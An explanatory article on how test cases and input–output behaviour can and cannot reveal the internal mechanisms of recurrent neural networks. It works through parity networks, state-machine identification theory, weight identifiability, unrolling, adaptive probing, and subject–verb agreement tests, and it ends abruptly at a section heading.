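# Explaining how recurrent neural networks work from their behaviour on test cases

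## What a recurrent network computes and what a test case can show

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is a neural network for sequences such as text, speech or daily rainfall. It reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Each number in the hidden state is a hidden unit. At every step, the network computes a new hidden state from the current element and the old hidden state, then computes its output from the new state. An early input can affect a late output only through the hidden state.

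Training adjusts the weights that control the update until the outputs on a set of examples are good. This produces a working network but doesn't explain its mechanism, meaning the internal states and updates by which it turns inputs into outputs. One way to learn the mechanism is to write down rival explanations, look for an input sequence on which they predict different responses, called a test case, and run the network on it. The outputs are behavioural evidence, meaning evidence that can be gathered without access to the hidden state. An experimenter with more access can also record or change the hidden state. Test cases can easily settle some questions about a mechanism but cannot settle others, and a network with two hidden units is enough to show both.

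RNNs were the leading method in machine translation in the mid-2010s, until transformers largely replaced them. A transformer looks up earlier elements directly, using an operation called attention, and has to store more as the input grows. Recurrence has since returned to language models, mostly mixed with attention. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven high-performing models with public weights as of September 2026. Five of them, from the Qwen, Kimi and GLM families, have roughly three recurrent layers for every attention layer. All eleven keep some way of retrieving individual earlier tokens. In the small open models described in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026), 80% of the layers are recurrent, which saves memory on long inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts two related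 designs, Mamba and RWKV, as modern RNNs. Outside language, *RiverFormer* (Ozer, Papp and colleagues, 2026) reports that operational river-flow forecasting still relies mainly on recurrent models, though the paper's own transformer outperformed a recurrent model trained on the same data.

### The update at each step

The simplest RNN has this update:

$$h_t = \tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b), \qquad y_t = W_y h_t$$

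Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ the hidden state and $y_t$ the output. The matrices $W_x$, $W_h$ and $W_y$ and the vector $b$ hold the weights, which stay the same at every step. The function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The network combines the input and the previous state only through a sum, which *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Li, 2015) describes as a weak form of coupling. Within that sum, a given input contributes the same amount to a given unit whatever came earlier, so only tanh can make the input's effect depend on its context.

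Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, add gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and the previous hidden state, and then multiplies into something else. An LSTM also carries a second vector, the cell state $c_t$:

$$c_t = f \odot c_{t-1} + i \odot g, \qquad h_t = o \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

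The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The forget gate $f$ sets how much of each old cell value to keep, the input gate $i$ sets how much of the new content $g$ to add, and the output gate $o$ sets how much of the cell to pass to the hidden state. When $f$ is 1 and $i$ is 0, a cell value passes through the step unchanged, so an LSTM can hold a number over a long stretch of input. This design also helps training, because in a simple RNN the error signal tends to shrink as it travels back through many steps.

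The gated recurrent unit (GRU), introduced by Cho and colleagues in 2014, does a similar job with one vector. It computes a candidate $\tilde{h}_t$ for the new hidden state, and an update gate $z$ blends the candidate with the old state: $h_t = (1-z) \odot h_{t-1} + z \odot \tilde{h}_t$. A reset gate scales down the old state's contribution to the candidate. An experimenter has two vectors to record in an LSTM, and looking only at $h_t$ can miss a value that the output gate is currently blocking.

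For many purposes the details of the update do not matter. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) write any such network as $h_t = f_h(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ and $y_t = f_y(h_t)$, where $f_h$ maps the old state and the input to the new state, and $f_y$ maps the state to the output. For an LSTM, $h_t$ must then include the cell state.

### Function, algorithm and units

The statement that a network "adds up the 1s in its input" could mean three things. It could be a claim about the function, that the output equals the sum for every input sequence. It could be a claim about the algorithm, that the network keeps a running total and increases it by one at each 1. Or it could be a claim about the units, such as that hidden unit 17 holds the total. The first claim can be true while the other two are false, for example if the network keeps separate totals for even and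 odd positions and adds them at the end.

The division follows one that the vision scientist David Marr proposed for studying information processing in general. He separated three levels: what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and what physically carries out the solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) traces much of the confusion over whether different networks learn the same solution back to comparisons that mixed these levels. In that paper, networks whose circuits looked different shared a solution at a more abstract level.

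*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, treats the levels as a chain of many-to-one maps. The full state of the units determines the state of the algorithm, and with it the function, but many algorithms can compute the same function and many arrangements of units can carry out the same algorithm. Someone working from behaviour therefore starts at the level that determines the least about the others. This matters in practice because, as Barez and colleagues point out, one of two models with identical input–output behaviour may rely on features that hold up in new conditions while the other relies on a brittle shortcut.

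### Network A: parity with two units

Parity is a convenient example. The input is a string of 0s and 1s, and after each symbol the network should output 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. Changing any one symbol flips the final answer, so the last few symbols alone are no help. Yet the task needs very little memory. A state machine, meaning a finite set of states with rules for moving between them on each symbol, can do it with two states, "even" and "odd". It switches states on a 1 and stays in the same state on a 0.

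Parity needs little memory, but it is still hard for some recurrent designs. Each 1 must raise the output when the count of 1s so far is even and lower it when the count is odd, which a plain sum cannot do. *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (2026) reports an experiment with five parallel parity problems on sequences of length 20. A single layer with tanh inside the recurrence learned the task with fewer than 20 hidden units. Networks with tanh only between layers failed with one or two layers, but came close to zero error with four or eight layers once they had more than 50 hidden units.

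Network A solves parity with two threshold units. A threshold unit fires (takes the value 1) when its total input exceeds a fixed number, and is otherwise 0. Write $s$ for the previous value of $h_1 - h_2$, and start both units at 0. Then:

- $h_1$ fires if $x + s$ exceeds 0.5;
- $h_2$ fires if $x + s$ exceeds 1.5;
- the output is $h_1 - h_2$.

This is the simple RNN update with a hard threshold in place of tanh. Since $s$ is the parity before the current symbol, $x + s$ can only be 0, 1 or 2. At 0 neither unit fires, at 1 only $h_1$ fires, and at 2 both fire and cancel. The output is therefore 1 when exactly one of the new symbol and the old parity is 1. The network runs as follows on the string 1101:

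| Symbol read | $s$ before | $x + s$ | New state $(h_1, h_2)$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | – | (0,0) | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (1,0) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | (1,1) | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0,0) | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (1,0) | 1 |

The string has three 1s, so the last output, 1, is correct. The network has passed through three hidden states, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). No input can produce the fourth combination, (0,1), because a total above 1.5 is also above 0.5.

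The network uses three states, one more than parity needs, because (0,0) and (1,1) are interchangeable. Both give output 0, and both give $s = 0$ at the next step. The update uses the old state only through $s$, so from either state an input of 0 leads to (0,0) and an input of 1 leads to (1,0). The two states therefore give the same outputs for every possible continuation, which makes them functionally equivalent. Two networks are also called functionally equivalent if they give the same outputs for every input sequence.

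The hidden state is (1,1) exactly when the count is even and the latest symbol was a 1. It is (0,0) at the start and when the count is even and the latest symbol was a 0. The hidden state therefore contains information about the latest symbol that isn't needed to compute parity. Someone who only recorded the hidden state could easily conclude that this information plays a role in the computation. That explanation would fit the recordings perfectly, but it would be wrong because the information affects no present or future output.

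Networks can compute the same function in quite different ways. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) sketches a network whose hidden state is a single number that starts at 1 and changes sign at each 1 in the input. At the end, 1 means even and −1 means odd. The update is $h_t = (1 - 2x_t)\,h_{t-1}$, which uses multiplication where network A uses thresholds. Models of this family need the negative multiplier. The paper cites a 2025 result by Sarrof and colleagues that a recurrent layer like Mamba's, with real diagonal transitions, cannot solve parity without a negative eigenvalue.

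Whether the sign-flipping network follows the same algorithm as network A depends on how much detail the algorithm includes. The two match if the algorithm is "keep one bit and flip it on each 1", but not if it includes "compare a sum with two thresholds". *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the line between algorithm and implementation is unclear in neural networks, and this is a small example. Anyone who claims that a network follows an algorithm therefore needs to state how much detail the claim covers. One workable convention is to merge functionally equivalent states and compare the resulting state machines. By that standard, the two networks follow the same algorithm, because both reduce to the two-state machine.

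### Network B: right up to ten

Network B uses a different algorithm. One hidden unit counts the 1s, $h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t$, and ten threshold units take the count as input. The $k$-th threshold unit fires when the count is at least $k$. The odd-numbered units add 1 to the output and the even-numbered ones subtract 1. At a count of 3, for example, the first three fire and the output is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. At any count of 10 or more, all ten fire and their contributions cancel, so the output is always 0.

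A and B agree on all 2,047 binary strings of length 0 to 10. Of the 2,048 strings of length 11, they differ only on the string of eleven 1s, where A outputs 1 and B outputs 0. At length 12, they differ on twelve of the 4,096 strings, those with exactly one 0. At length 20, they differ on a quarter of all strings, so a handful of random ones would probably be enough to tell them apart.

A string separates A from B only if it contains an odd number of 1s greater than ten. A thousand 0s with six 1s scattered among them will not separate them, despite the string's length. We can find this condition by writing B down as an explanation and looking for where it fails. After merging equivalent states, B has eleven states, one for each count of 1s from 0 to 9 and one for ten or more.

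Trained networks show a similar split. Van Rossem and Saxe trained RNNs on parity while varying the size of the training set and the scale of the initial weights. Every network fitted its training strings, but accuracy on strings of length 100 jumped from chance to perfect once the training set was large enough and the initial weights were small enough. An extrapolation test (a test case outside the range of the training data) thus easily separated two groups of networks that behaviour on the training strings could not have told apart.

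If a network passes on eleven 1s, that rules out B as an explanation of it but does not show that it computes parity. A counter with twelve reading units also passes that test, yet it fails on thirteen 1s, and for any finite set of strings, some counter passes on all of them. Drawing a conclusion about every string from finitely many tests therefore requires a further assumption, such as a limit on how many states the network has. There are theorems about which assumptions suffice.

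No assumption of that kind helps with claims about units. In network A, $h_1$ computes OR, firing when the new symbol or the old parity is 1, and $h_2$ computes AND, firing when both are. Swapping the two units, along with their weights, gives a copy of A whose first unit computes AND. van Rossem and Saxe mention this kind of reordering as an example of detail in a network's parameters that has no bearing on its algorithm. The copy gives the same output as A on every string, even though "the first unit computes OR" is true only of A. The sign-flipping network also agrees with A on every string, and it has no OR unit at all. Trained networks can also behave alike and differ inside. Telling A from its reordered copy requires reading the hidden state. After a single 1, A is in state (1,0) and the copy is in state (0,1).

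## What input and output can determine in theory

In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about a state machine without opening it. The experimenter feeds in symbols one at a time and records the outputs, each of which depends only on the machine's current state. An RNN fits this description if its hidden states fall into finitely many groups of equivalent states, as those of networks A and B do.

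Two states are distinguishable if some input string produces different outputs from them. If no string does, the states are functionally equivalent, and no experiment on the sealed box will ever tell them apart. Moore also proved something less obvious. There are machines in which every pair of states is distinguishable, yet no single experiment can determine which state the machine started in, even for someone who has the full design. A machine with four states shows how this happens:

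| State | Output | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | s | r |
| q | 0 | p | r |
| r | 0 | s | s |
| s | 1 | q | q |

If the first symbol is 0, p and r both lead to s, and nothing after that can show which of the two was the starting state. If the first symbol is 1, the same happens to p and q. Every experiment has to begin with 0 or 1, so it always loses some information about the starting state.

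The difficulty disappears if the experimenter can reset the machine and try both. *Automata, experiments with*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, lists the ability to reset as the usual assumption behind experiments with several input strings. This assumption holds for an RNN on a computer, which starts every run from the same hidden state.

### How long a separating string has to be

Suppose a machine has two possible outputs and $N$ states, no two of them equivalent. A procedure called partition refinement shows how long a string the experimenter might need to tell two states apart.

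We first group the states by the output they show before reading any symbols. This gives two groups, because if all the states showed the same output, they would all be equivalent. In each round, we then separate two states in the same group if some symbol takes them into different groups. After $k$ rounds, two states share a group exactly when no string of $k$ or fewer symbols distinguishes them.

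If a round splits no groups, no later round will either, because each round depends only on the groups left by the previous one. States that still share a group at that point are equivalent, but by assumption no two states are equivalent, so every group contains one state. Each earlier round adds at least one group. The procedure starts with two groups and ends with $N$, so it takes at most $N-2$ rounds, and strings of at most $N-2$ symbols are enough to distinguish any two states.

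The Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives the bound as $r-1$ for $r$ states and states that it cannot be lowered. The difference of one depends on whether the output before the first input symbol counts.

Network B needs the full length. On its eleven merged states, the counts 0 to 9 and "ten or more", the refinement runs as follows:

| Symbols allowed | State that splits off | Groups so far |
|---|---|---|
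| 0 | (even counts and odd counts separate) | 2 |
| 1 | ten or more | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 |
| … | … | … |
| 9 | 2 | 11 |

If the count is even, a single 1 changes the output, except at "ten or more", where the output stays at 0. Two 1s distinguish 9 from the smaller odd counts, three distinguish 8 from the smaller even counts, and so on. The last pair to separate is 0 and 2, which takes nine 1s, or $N-2$ for $N = 11$.

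Two networks can be compared by pooling their states. The argument holds even if a machine cannot move between all its states, so it applies to the pool as well. Network A has two inequivalent states and B has eleven, and none of A's is equivalent to any of B's. The pool therefore has 13 inequivalent states, and the bound is 11 symbols. The shortest string that separates A from B is eleven 1s, so the bound is exact here too.

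The same reasoning can show that an unknown network computes parity. If the network has at most $n$ inequivalent states, its states and the two parity states together number at most $n+2$, so if the network ever disagrees with parity, it does so on some string of at most $n$ symbols. Suppose we know only that network A has two threshold units and no other memory. Each unit is either on or off, so the network has at most four states. If it gives the right output after every symbol on all 16 strings of length 4, it computes parity on strings of any length.

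Sixteen test cases could hardly show more than this, but the method scales badly. A network of twenty threshold units can have about a million states, so the test strings would have to be about a million symbols long. For 32 hidden units stored as 32-bit numbers, the limit is $2^{1024}$ states. A trained network probably uses far fewer inequivalent states, but the experimenter would need a reason beyond the test results to believe that.

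Without a limit on the number of states, no finite set of test cases is enough, because a counter like B with enough reading units passes them all. The problem extends beyond parity. For any function and any finite test set, one can build a machine with a separate state for each string up to the length of the longest test. The machine gives the right output for each of these strings and outputs 0 for every longer one.

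According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, no algorithm can identify every machine whose number of states is unknown, but experimenters can still identify a large share of them. Algorithms that learn a state machine by queries avoid this limit by assuming a helper who can say whether a proposed machine is correct.

### When equal behaviour implies equal weights

A limit on the number of states does not help with claims about units, as network A and its reordered copy showed. But for a different class of networks, outputs determine almost everything about the units too.

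Albertini and Sontag, in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, studied networks of this form, which start from $h_0 = 0$:

$$h_t = D\,h_{t-1} + \sigma(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t), \qquad y_t = W_y h_t$$

The matrix $D$ is diagonal and lets each unit keep a multiple of its old value. With $D = 0$ and $\sigma = \tanh$, this is the simple RNN without the vector $b$. The function $\sigma$ must be smooth and odd, meaning that $\sigma(-z) = -\sigma(z)$. Its slope at zero must not be zero, infinitely many of its derivatives at zero must be non-zero, and its slope must vanish for very large inputs. The function tanh meets all of these conditions. The weights must meet three more:

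- Every unit receives some input directly, and no two units have the same input weights or exactly opposite ones.
- Every unit has a non-zero weight to at least one output.
- The columns of $W_x$, $(D+W_h)W_x$, $(D+W_h)^2W_x$ and so on together span the whole space of hidden states. Control theorists call this controllability. It means that in a linear version of the network, inputs could push the hidden state in any direction.

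These conditions are generic, meaning that the weights that violate them are the zeros of a finite number of polynomials. Weights drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy the conditions with probability 1.

According to the theorem, if two such networks give the same outputs for every input sequence, they have the same number of units and the same weights, up to reordering the units and flipping their signs. Flipping a unit's sign means reversing the signs of all its incoming and outgoing weights. Because $\sigma$ is odd, the unit's value changes sign, and the reversed outgoing weights cancel the change. A unit's connection to itself is both incoming and outgoing, so its sign reverses twice and the weight stays the same. A network with $n$ units has $2^n\,n!$ such versions, including the original. This number is finite, 8 for two units and about $10^{45}$ for 32, and the versions differ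 only in the order and signs of their units.

A network with one unit shows why this works. Let $h_t = \tanh(a h_{t-1} + b x_t)$ and $y_t = c h_t$, with neither $b$ nor $c$ equal to zero. If the first input is $u$, the first output is

$$c\tanh(bu) = cb\,u - \tfrac{1}{3}\,cb^3u^3 + \dots$$

Suppose another network, with weights $a'$, $b'$ and $c'$, gives the same first output for every $u$. Then the coefficients must agree, so $cb = c'b'$ and $cb^3 = c'b'^3$. Dividing the second equation by the first gives $b^2 = b'^2$. Either $b' = b$ and $c' = c$, or $b' = -b$ and $c' = -c$.

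The second output then determines $a$. After an input of $u$ followed by 0, it is $c\tanh(a\tanh(bu))$, whose slope at $u = 0$ is $cab$. Since $cb = c'b'$, it follows that $a' = a$.

Albertini and Sontag's *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, the companion paper on networks in continuous time, uses the same comparison of coefficients to build intuition and also explains what happens with a linear $\sigma$. The first output would be $cbu$, so only the product $cb$ would affect the behaviour, and the pair $b = 1$, $c = 2$ would behave exactly like $b = 2$, $c = 1$. With many units, any invertible change of coordinates in the hidden state would leave the outputs unchanged, so infinitely many weight settings would share one behaviour, whereas the nonlinearity leaves only finitely many.

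The general proof follows the same order. The first output is $W_y\,\sigma(W_x u)$, a sum of one curve per unit. A lemma shows that if the curves' input weights differ by more than sign, no curve equals a sum of the others, so two equal sums must consist of the same curves. This determines the number of units and the matrices $W_x$ and $W_y$. The later outputs determine $D$ and $W_h$.

The theorem requires much more than an experimenter usually has. It takes the form of the network as given, although for continuous time the companion paper shows that the outputs also largely determine $\sigma$. It doesn't cover LSTMs, GRUs or network A, whose units have thresholds and identical input weights. The theorem also needs outputs for every real-valued input. A network that reads only 0s and 1s provides just two values of $u$, and in the one-unit case a single number, $c\tanh(b)$, cannot determine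 both $b$ and $c$.

The outputs have to be exact as well. The two one-unit networks with $b = 1$, $c = 2$ and with $b = 2$, $c = 1$ give first outputs of 1.52 and 0.96 at $u = 1$, but at $u = 0.01$ their first outputs differ by only about two millionths. An experimenter who can use only small inputs, or can read the output to only a few decimal places, is in the same position as in the linear case. The theorem also doesn't cover networks whose outputs are nearly equal, and the weights of such networks can be very different. If two units have almost the same input weights, for example, the outputs hardly depend on how the output weight is divided between them.

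Even with all of this granted, the experimenter would obtain only the weights, which whoever trained the network already has. The weights determine every hidden state on every input, but reading them does not show which states are equivalent or what the network keeps track of. One could read all the weights of network B without noticing that it fails at eleven 1s. The theorem is important instead because it shows that two networks of this type that behave identically on all inputs must also be identical inside, except for labelling. If trained networks behave alike but compute differently, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail.

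### The unrolled copy

The assumption about the form of the network can easily fail. For inputs of a fixed length, a network with no recurrence can produce the same outputs as any RNN. *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020), a review of recurrence in vision, describes how to build one by a method called unrolling. The new network has one copy of the RNN's hidden units for each time step. Where the RNN feeds its hidden state back into itself, the new network connects each copy to the next with the same weights. Information travels in one direction, so the network is feed-forward.

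Unrolling network A for three symbols produces a network with three layers of two threshold units each. The second layer takes as input the second symbol and the difference between the outputs of the two first-layer units. The third layer takes the third symbol and the difference between the outputs of the two second-layer units. The unrolled network gives the same outputs as A on every string of three symbols.

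*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) discusses unrolling an RNN into a larger feed-forward network, so that tools made for feed-forward networks can prove its properties. It counts $(t-1)\cdot n$ new nodes for $n$ memory units and $t$ steps, or 3,168 for 32 units and 100 steps. Proving properties gets exponentially harder as the network grows, so this is practical only for small networks and few steps.

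In a stricter feed-forward design, each layer takes input only from the layer before it, so the layers must also pass along the inputs not yet used and the outputs already computed. *Approximation Bounds for Recurrent Neural Networks with Application to Regression* (2024) gives an explicit version for a recurrent layer of width $W$ run for $t_0$ steps. The feed-forward network has width $(2t_0-1)W$ and depth $t_0+1$. For the same example, with $W=32$ and $t_0=100$, that is a width of 6,368 units and a depth of 101 layers.

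An RNN and its unrolled copy give the same output on every test case of the chosen length. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to show that, in some cases, behaviour provides no evidence about mechanism. How much this matters depends on the claim being made. An experimenter would be right to say that the unrolled copy of A still keeps one bit and flips it on each 1, but wrong to say that it carries a hidden state around a loop.

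A lookup table is a more troubling alternative. It also gives the same answers for strings of 20 symbols, but it uses about a million entries and keeps no running parity.

Testing on longer inputs can rule out a particular unrolled copy or table, but not a larger one. A copy unrolled for 20 steps has no layer to read the 21st symbol, and a table for 20 symbols has no entry for a string of 21, but a copy or table built for 21 symbols would pass the same test. Size is a better argument against the table, since one that covered every string of 100 symbols would need $2^{100}$ entries, more than any computer could store. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte similarly note that, in brains and engineered systems, an RNN that fits the available hardware may become unworkably deep when unrolled. However, these arguments about size require some knowledge of how large the network is, which we can't get from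 input and output alone.

### Fixed and adaptive questioning

So far the rival explanations have included every machine of a certain size or every network of a certain form. Often an experimenter has a short list of rivals and only needs to find out which one is correct. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber, 2024) analyses this situation. An interrogator, which is a computer program, has a list $D$ of functions, no two of which are equivalent, and access to a black box that computes one of them. It must identify that function with as few questions as possible, where each question is an input and the answer is the black box's output.

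The interrogator needs at most $|D|-1$ questions. Any two functions on the list differ on some input, and the interrogator can find such an input by running both functions on successive inputs until their outputs differ. That input divides the list into two smaller lists, which the interrogator divides in the same way until each list contains one function. These divisions form a binary tree with $|D|$ leaves and therefore $|D|-1$ branching points, so asking the question at every branching point identifies the function.

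In the worst case, no shorter series of questions is enough. Suppose function $i$ returns 0 on the input $i$ and repeats every other input. Each question then confirms or rules out one candidate, so finding the right function can mean testing all but one of them. Other lists require far fewer questions. If each function always outputs its own number, one question is enough.

In the tree argument, the interrogator can choose all its questions in advance. This is fixed questioning, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics calls an unconditional experiment. In adaptive questioning, or a conditional experiment, each question can depend on earlier answers. Both need the same number of questions in the worst case, but on some lists adaptive questioning needs exponentially fewer.

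Herrmann and colleagues prove this with a family of artificial languages. Each string is a run of the first letter, then a run of the second, and so on through $k$ letters. The first run has length $n$, which can vary from string to string. Each later run is longer than $n$ by an offset that is fixed for the language and takes one of $M$ values. The black box takes the beginning of a string and returns the letters that may come next, or nothing if no string in the language begins that way.

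The adaptive interrogator starts with one copy of each of the first two letters, which fixes $n$ at 1. It then adds whichever letter the black box allows and queries it again. When the string is complete, the run lengths show all the offsets. The number of queries grows like $Mk$.

If the questions are fixed in advance, the interrogator can't use earlier answers to choose later questions. Any question about the last offset must begin with the correct earlier runs, or the answer will be empty. The interrogator doesn't know those runs, so it has to include every combination, and the number of questions grows like $M^k$. With six possible offsets and four letters, there are 216 languages. An adaptive interrogator needs at most 18 questions, while a fixed list needs at least 180.

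Herrmann and colleagues then tried this on 1,000 LSTMs, each with two layers of 32 units, which they trained to predict the next letter in one of 216 languages of this kind. The languages used four letters and offsets from −3 to 2. Six methods each summarised every LSTM in 16 numbers, which another LSTM, the emulator, used to imitate the original's predictions. The emulation loss measures how far the emulator's predictions are from the original's, so lower is better.

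Two methods fed input sequences to the LSTM and recorded its outputs. The sequences were either fixed after training or adapted to the LSTM's outputs. The other four methods read the weights. One used simple statistics of each weight matrix, one treated all the weights as one long vector, and one was a transformer that read the weights unit by unit. The fourth, DWSNet, ignores the order of the units by design. The table gives the losses on LSTMs whose tasks were not in the training set, both for the languages and for a second collection of LSTMs. Each LSTM in the second collection classifies handwritten digits and was trained on digits rotated by its own angle.

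| Method | Languages | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive probing | 0.015 | 0.017 |
| Fixed probing | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| Transformer on the weights | 0.043 | 0.067 |
| Weights as one vector | 0.045 | 0.024 |
| DWSNet | 0.046 | 0.024 |
| Weight statistics | 0.051 | 0.039 |

On the languages, both probing methods did much better than any method that read the weights. The gap between the two probing methods is less certain, since their 95% intervals overlap slightly (0.008 to 0.022 for adaptive and 0.019 to 0.029 for fixed). However, only the adaptive summaries let the emulator reproduce how well each original LSTM performed, which is further evidence of a gap. The probing sequences also came to resemble the strategy in the proof. For an LSTM trained on the offsets −3, −1 and 1, adaptive probers that could use 12 or more symbols learned to feed it strings from its own language, while a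 prober limited to 7 symbols learned nothing useful.

Adapting made no difference on the digits, where early answers are probably less useful for choosing later questions. Adaptive probing was also less stable in training, and all the networks were small.

The weights determine the outputs, so the methods that read them had all the information they needed but failed to extract it. This is partly because reordering the units changes the weights but not the function. Herrmann and colleagues shuffled the units during training to help two of the methods with this, but DWSNet doesn't have this problem and did no better on the languages. The test also favours probing, because it scores a summary by how well it predicts outputs. For some other properties of the digit networks, such as how long they had been trained, DWSNet was the most consistent method.

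Herrmann and colleagues concede that no prober, fixed or adaptive, can distinguish two RNNs that compute the same function with different algorithms. Network A and the network that flips the sign of a single number would therefore receive the same 16 numbers, however many inputs the prober tried. This limit is compatible with Albertini and Sontag's theorem, which concerns simpler networks with real-valued inputs, whereas Herrmann and colleagues' language models are LSTMs that read one of a few symbols at each step.

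## Building a test set that separates rival explanations

The interrogator that Herrmann and colleagues analysed started with a complete list of candidates. With a trained network, the experimenter has to write the list, and a test set will separate explanations that nobody thought of only by luck. The work has five steps:

1. Write each rival explanation as a rule that gives a definite answer for any input.
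2. Find inputs on which the rules give different answers.
3. Generate many inputs of that kind, balanced so that no irrelevant feature predicts the correct answer.
4. Run a baseline, meaning a simple model that has access only to surface cues such as word frequency. If the baseline does well, so could a network that has learned nothing more.
5. Write down what each rule predicts, and how to score the outputs, before running the network.

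Subject–verb agreement in English is a good example, because researchers tested RNNs on it for years and changed their conclusions more than once.

### Four rules for choosing a verb

An English verb in the present tense has to match its subject in number (singular or plural), so we write "the key is" but "the keys are". If the subject is a longer phrase, the verb matches the head noun, the noun that the rest of the phrase describes. The head noun of "the keys to the cabinet" is "keys", so the next word can be "are" but not "is". We can test a language model (a network trained to predict the next word) by giving it this phrase and comparing the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is".

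A model that prefers "are" here may have found the head noun, but it may also just match the first noun. The table shows what four rules predict:

| Phrase before the verb | First noun | Last noun | Majority of nouns | Head noun | What the phrase separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the key | singular | singular | singular | singular | nothing |
| the keys to the cabinet | plural | singular | tie | plural | last noun from first and head |
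| the keys to the cabinet by the door | plural | singular | singular | plural | first and head from last and majority |
| in the cabinet the keys to the box | singular | singular | singular | plural | head from the other three |
| in the cabinets the key to the box | plural | singular | singular | singular | first from the other three |
| in the cabinet the key to the boxes | singular | plural | singular | singular | last from the other three |

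The last three phrases are enough to identify any of the four rules. Three of the rules each give "plural" for a different phrase, and the majority rule gives "singular" for all three.

However, a model that always answers "singular" would give the same results. Swapping singular and plural in all three phrases separates it from the majority rule, which then gives "plural". The resulting six phrases can't separate "always plural" from "plural if any noun is plural", because each phrase contains a plural noun. Those two rules differ only when all three nouns are singular. A balanced test set therefore needs all eight combinations, including the two that look trivial because the nouns agree.

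Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, used every combination of singular and plural nouns for this reason. They point out that a model might prefer singular verbs because they are more common, or plural verbs whenever a sentence has several nouns, which works well when the nouns are joined by "and".

### Agreement in Wikipedia sentences

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, took about 1.35 million natural sentences from Wikipedia, cut each one off just before a present-tense verb, and trained an LSTM with 50 hidden units to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. They used 9% of the sentences for training and 90% for testing. The LSTM got only 0.83% of the test sentences wrong.

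Their baseline was an LSTM that received only the nouns, in their original order. Its error rate was 4.2% with common nouns alone and 4.5% when pronouns and names were included. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide, since a model can reach about 95% without seeing any verbs or prepositions. *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* (Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues, 2018) reports that 94.7% of the test sentences have no attractor, which is a noun between the subject and the verb that has the opposite number from the subject. This explains the high accuracy, because the last-noun rule is right in those sentences if we count pronouns as nouns.

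Sentences with attractors are more informative because the last-noun rule is always wrong when the last noun before the verb is an attractor. The noun-only baselines were wrong on 46.4% and 40% of these sentences, but the full LSTM was wrong on 6.5% of those with singular subjects and 5.4% of those with plural ones. With four attractors, the LSTM's error rate was 17.6%, while a baseline's reached 84%. The LSTM must have used something besides the sequence of nouns. Small grammatical words seem to have helped it. In sentences with one attractor and a relative clause, its error rate was 9.9% when a word such as "that" introduced the clause and 25% when none did.

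When Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM of the same size to predict the next word, its error rate was 6.78% overall, and it did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A far larger language model from Google had an error rate of 28.5% on sentences with one attractor. They concluded that learning to predict the next word does not teach a network this kind of agreement.

### Nonsense sentences

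In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model could choose "bark" over "barks" because it is dogs that bark, not neighbourhoods. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) removed this cue in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They collected sentences in which at least three words separate two words that must agree. They then made nine nonsense versions of each sentence by replacing every content word, such as a noun or verb, with a random one of the same grammatical form. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds".

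They tested LSTM language models trained on Wikipedia text in four languages. One of their baselines predicts each word from counts of sequences of up to five words. The table gives the accuracies in percent:

| Language | Original sentences | LSTM, originals | LSTM, nonsense | Baseline, originals | Baseline, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 92.1 | 85.5 | 63.9 | 52.8 |
| English | 41 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 63.4 | 43.4 |
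| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7 | 80.8 | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Russian | 442 | 96.1 | 88.8 | 73.5 | 56.8 |

The LSTMs' accuracy fell by about 7 points on nonsense sentences in three languages and by 14 in Hebrew, so word meaning can explain only a small part of their success. Italian speakers' accuracy also fell by about 6 points, from 94.5% to 88.4%.

The English average combines two types of sentence for which accuracy changed in opposite directions. Accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.7% when a clause separates the subject from its verb. It rose from 67.5% to 82.5% when a conjunction joins two verbs, because some of the originals were ambiguous and the replacement words were less so. The Italian set is weak for a different reason: in 27 of the 119 originals, adjectives between the two agreeing words have the same grammatical number as those words, so a model can copy the number from a nearby word.

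Gulordava and colleagues also ran their English model on the 2016 test sentences. It did almost as well as the LSTM that Linzen and colleagues had trained directly on agreement, which overturned the conclusion that predicting the next word isn't enough to learn agreement. Gulordava and colleagues attributed the different result to careful tuning. Kuncoro and colleagues found that LSTM language models learn agreement if they are large enough.

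### The first noun and the last noun

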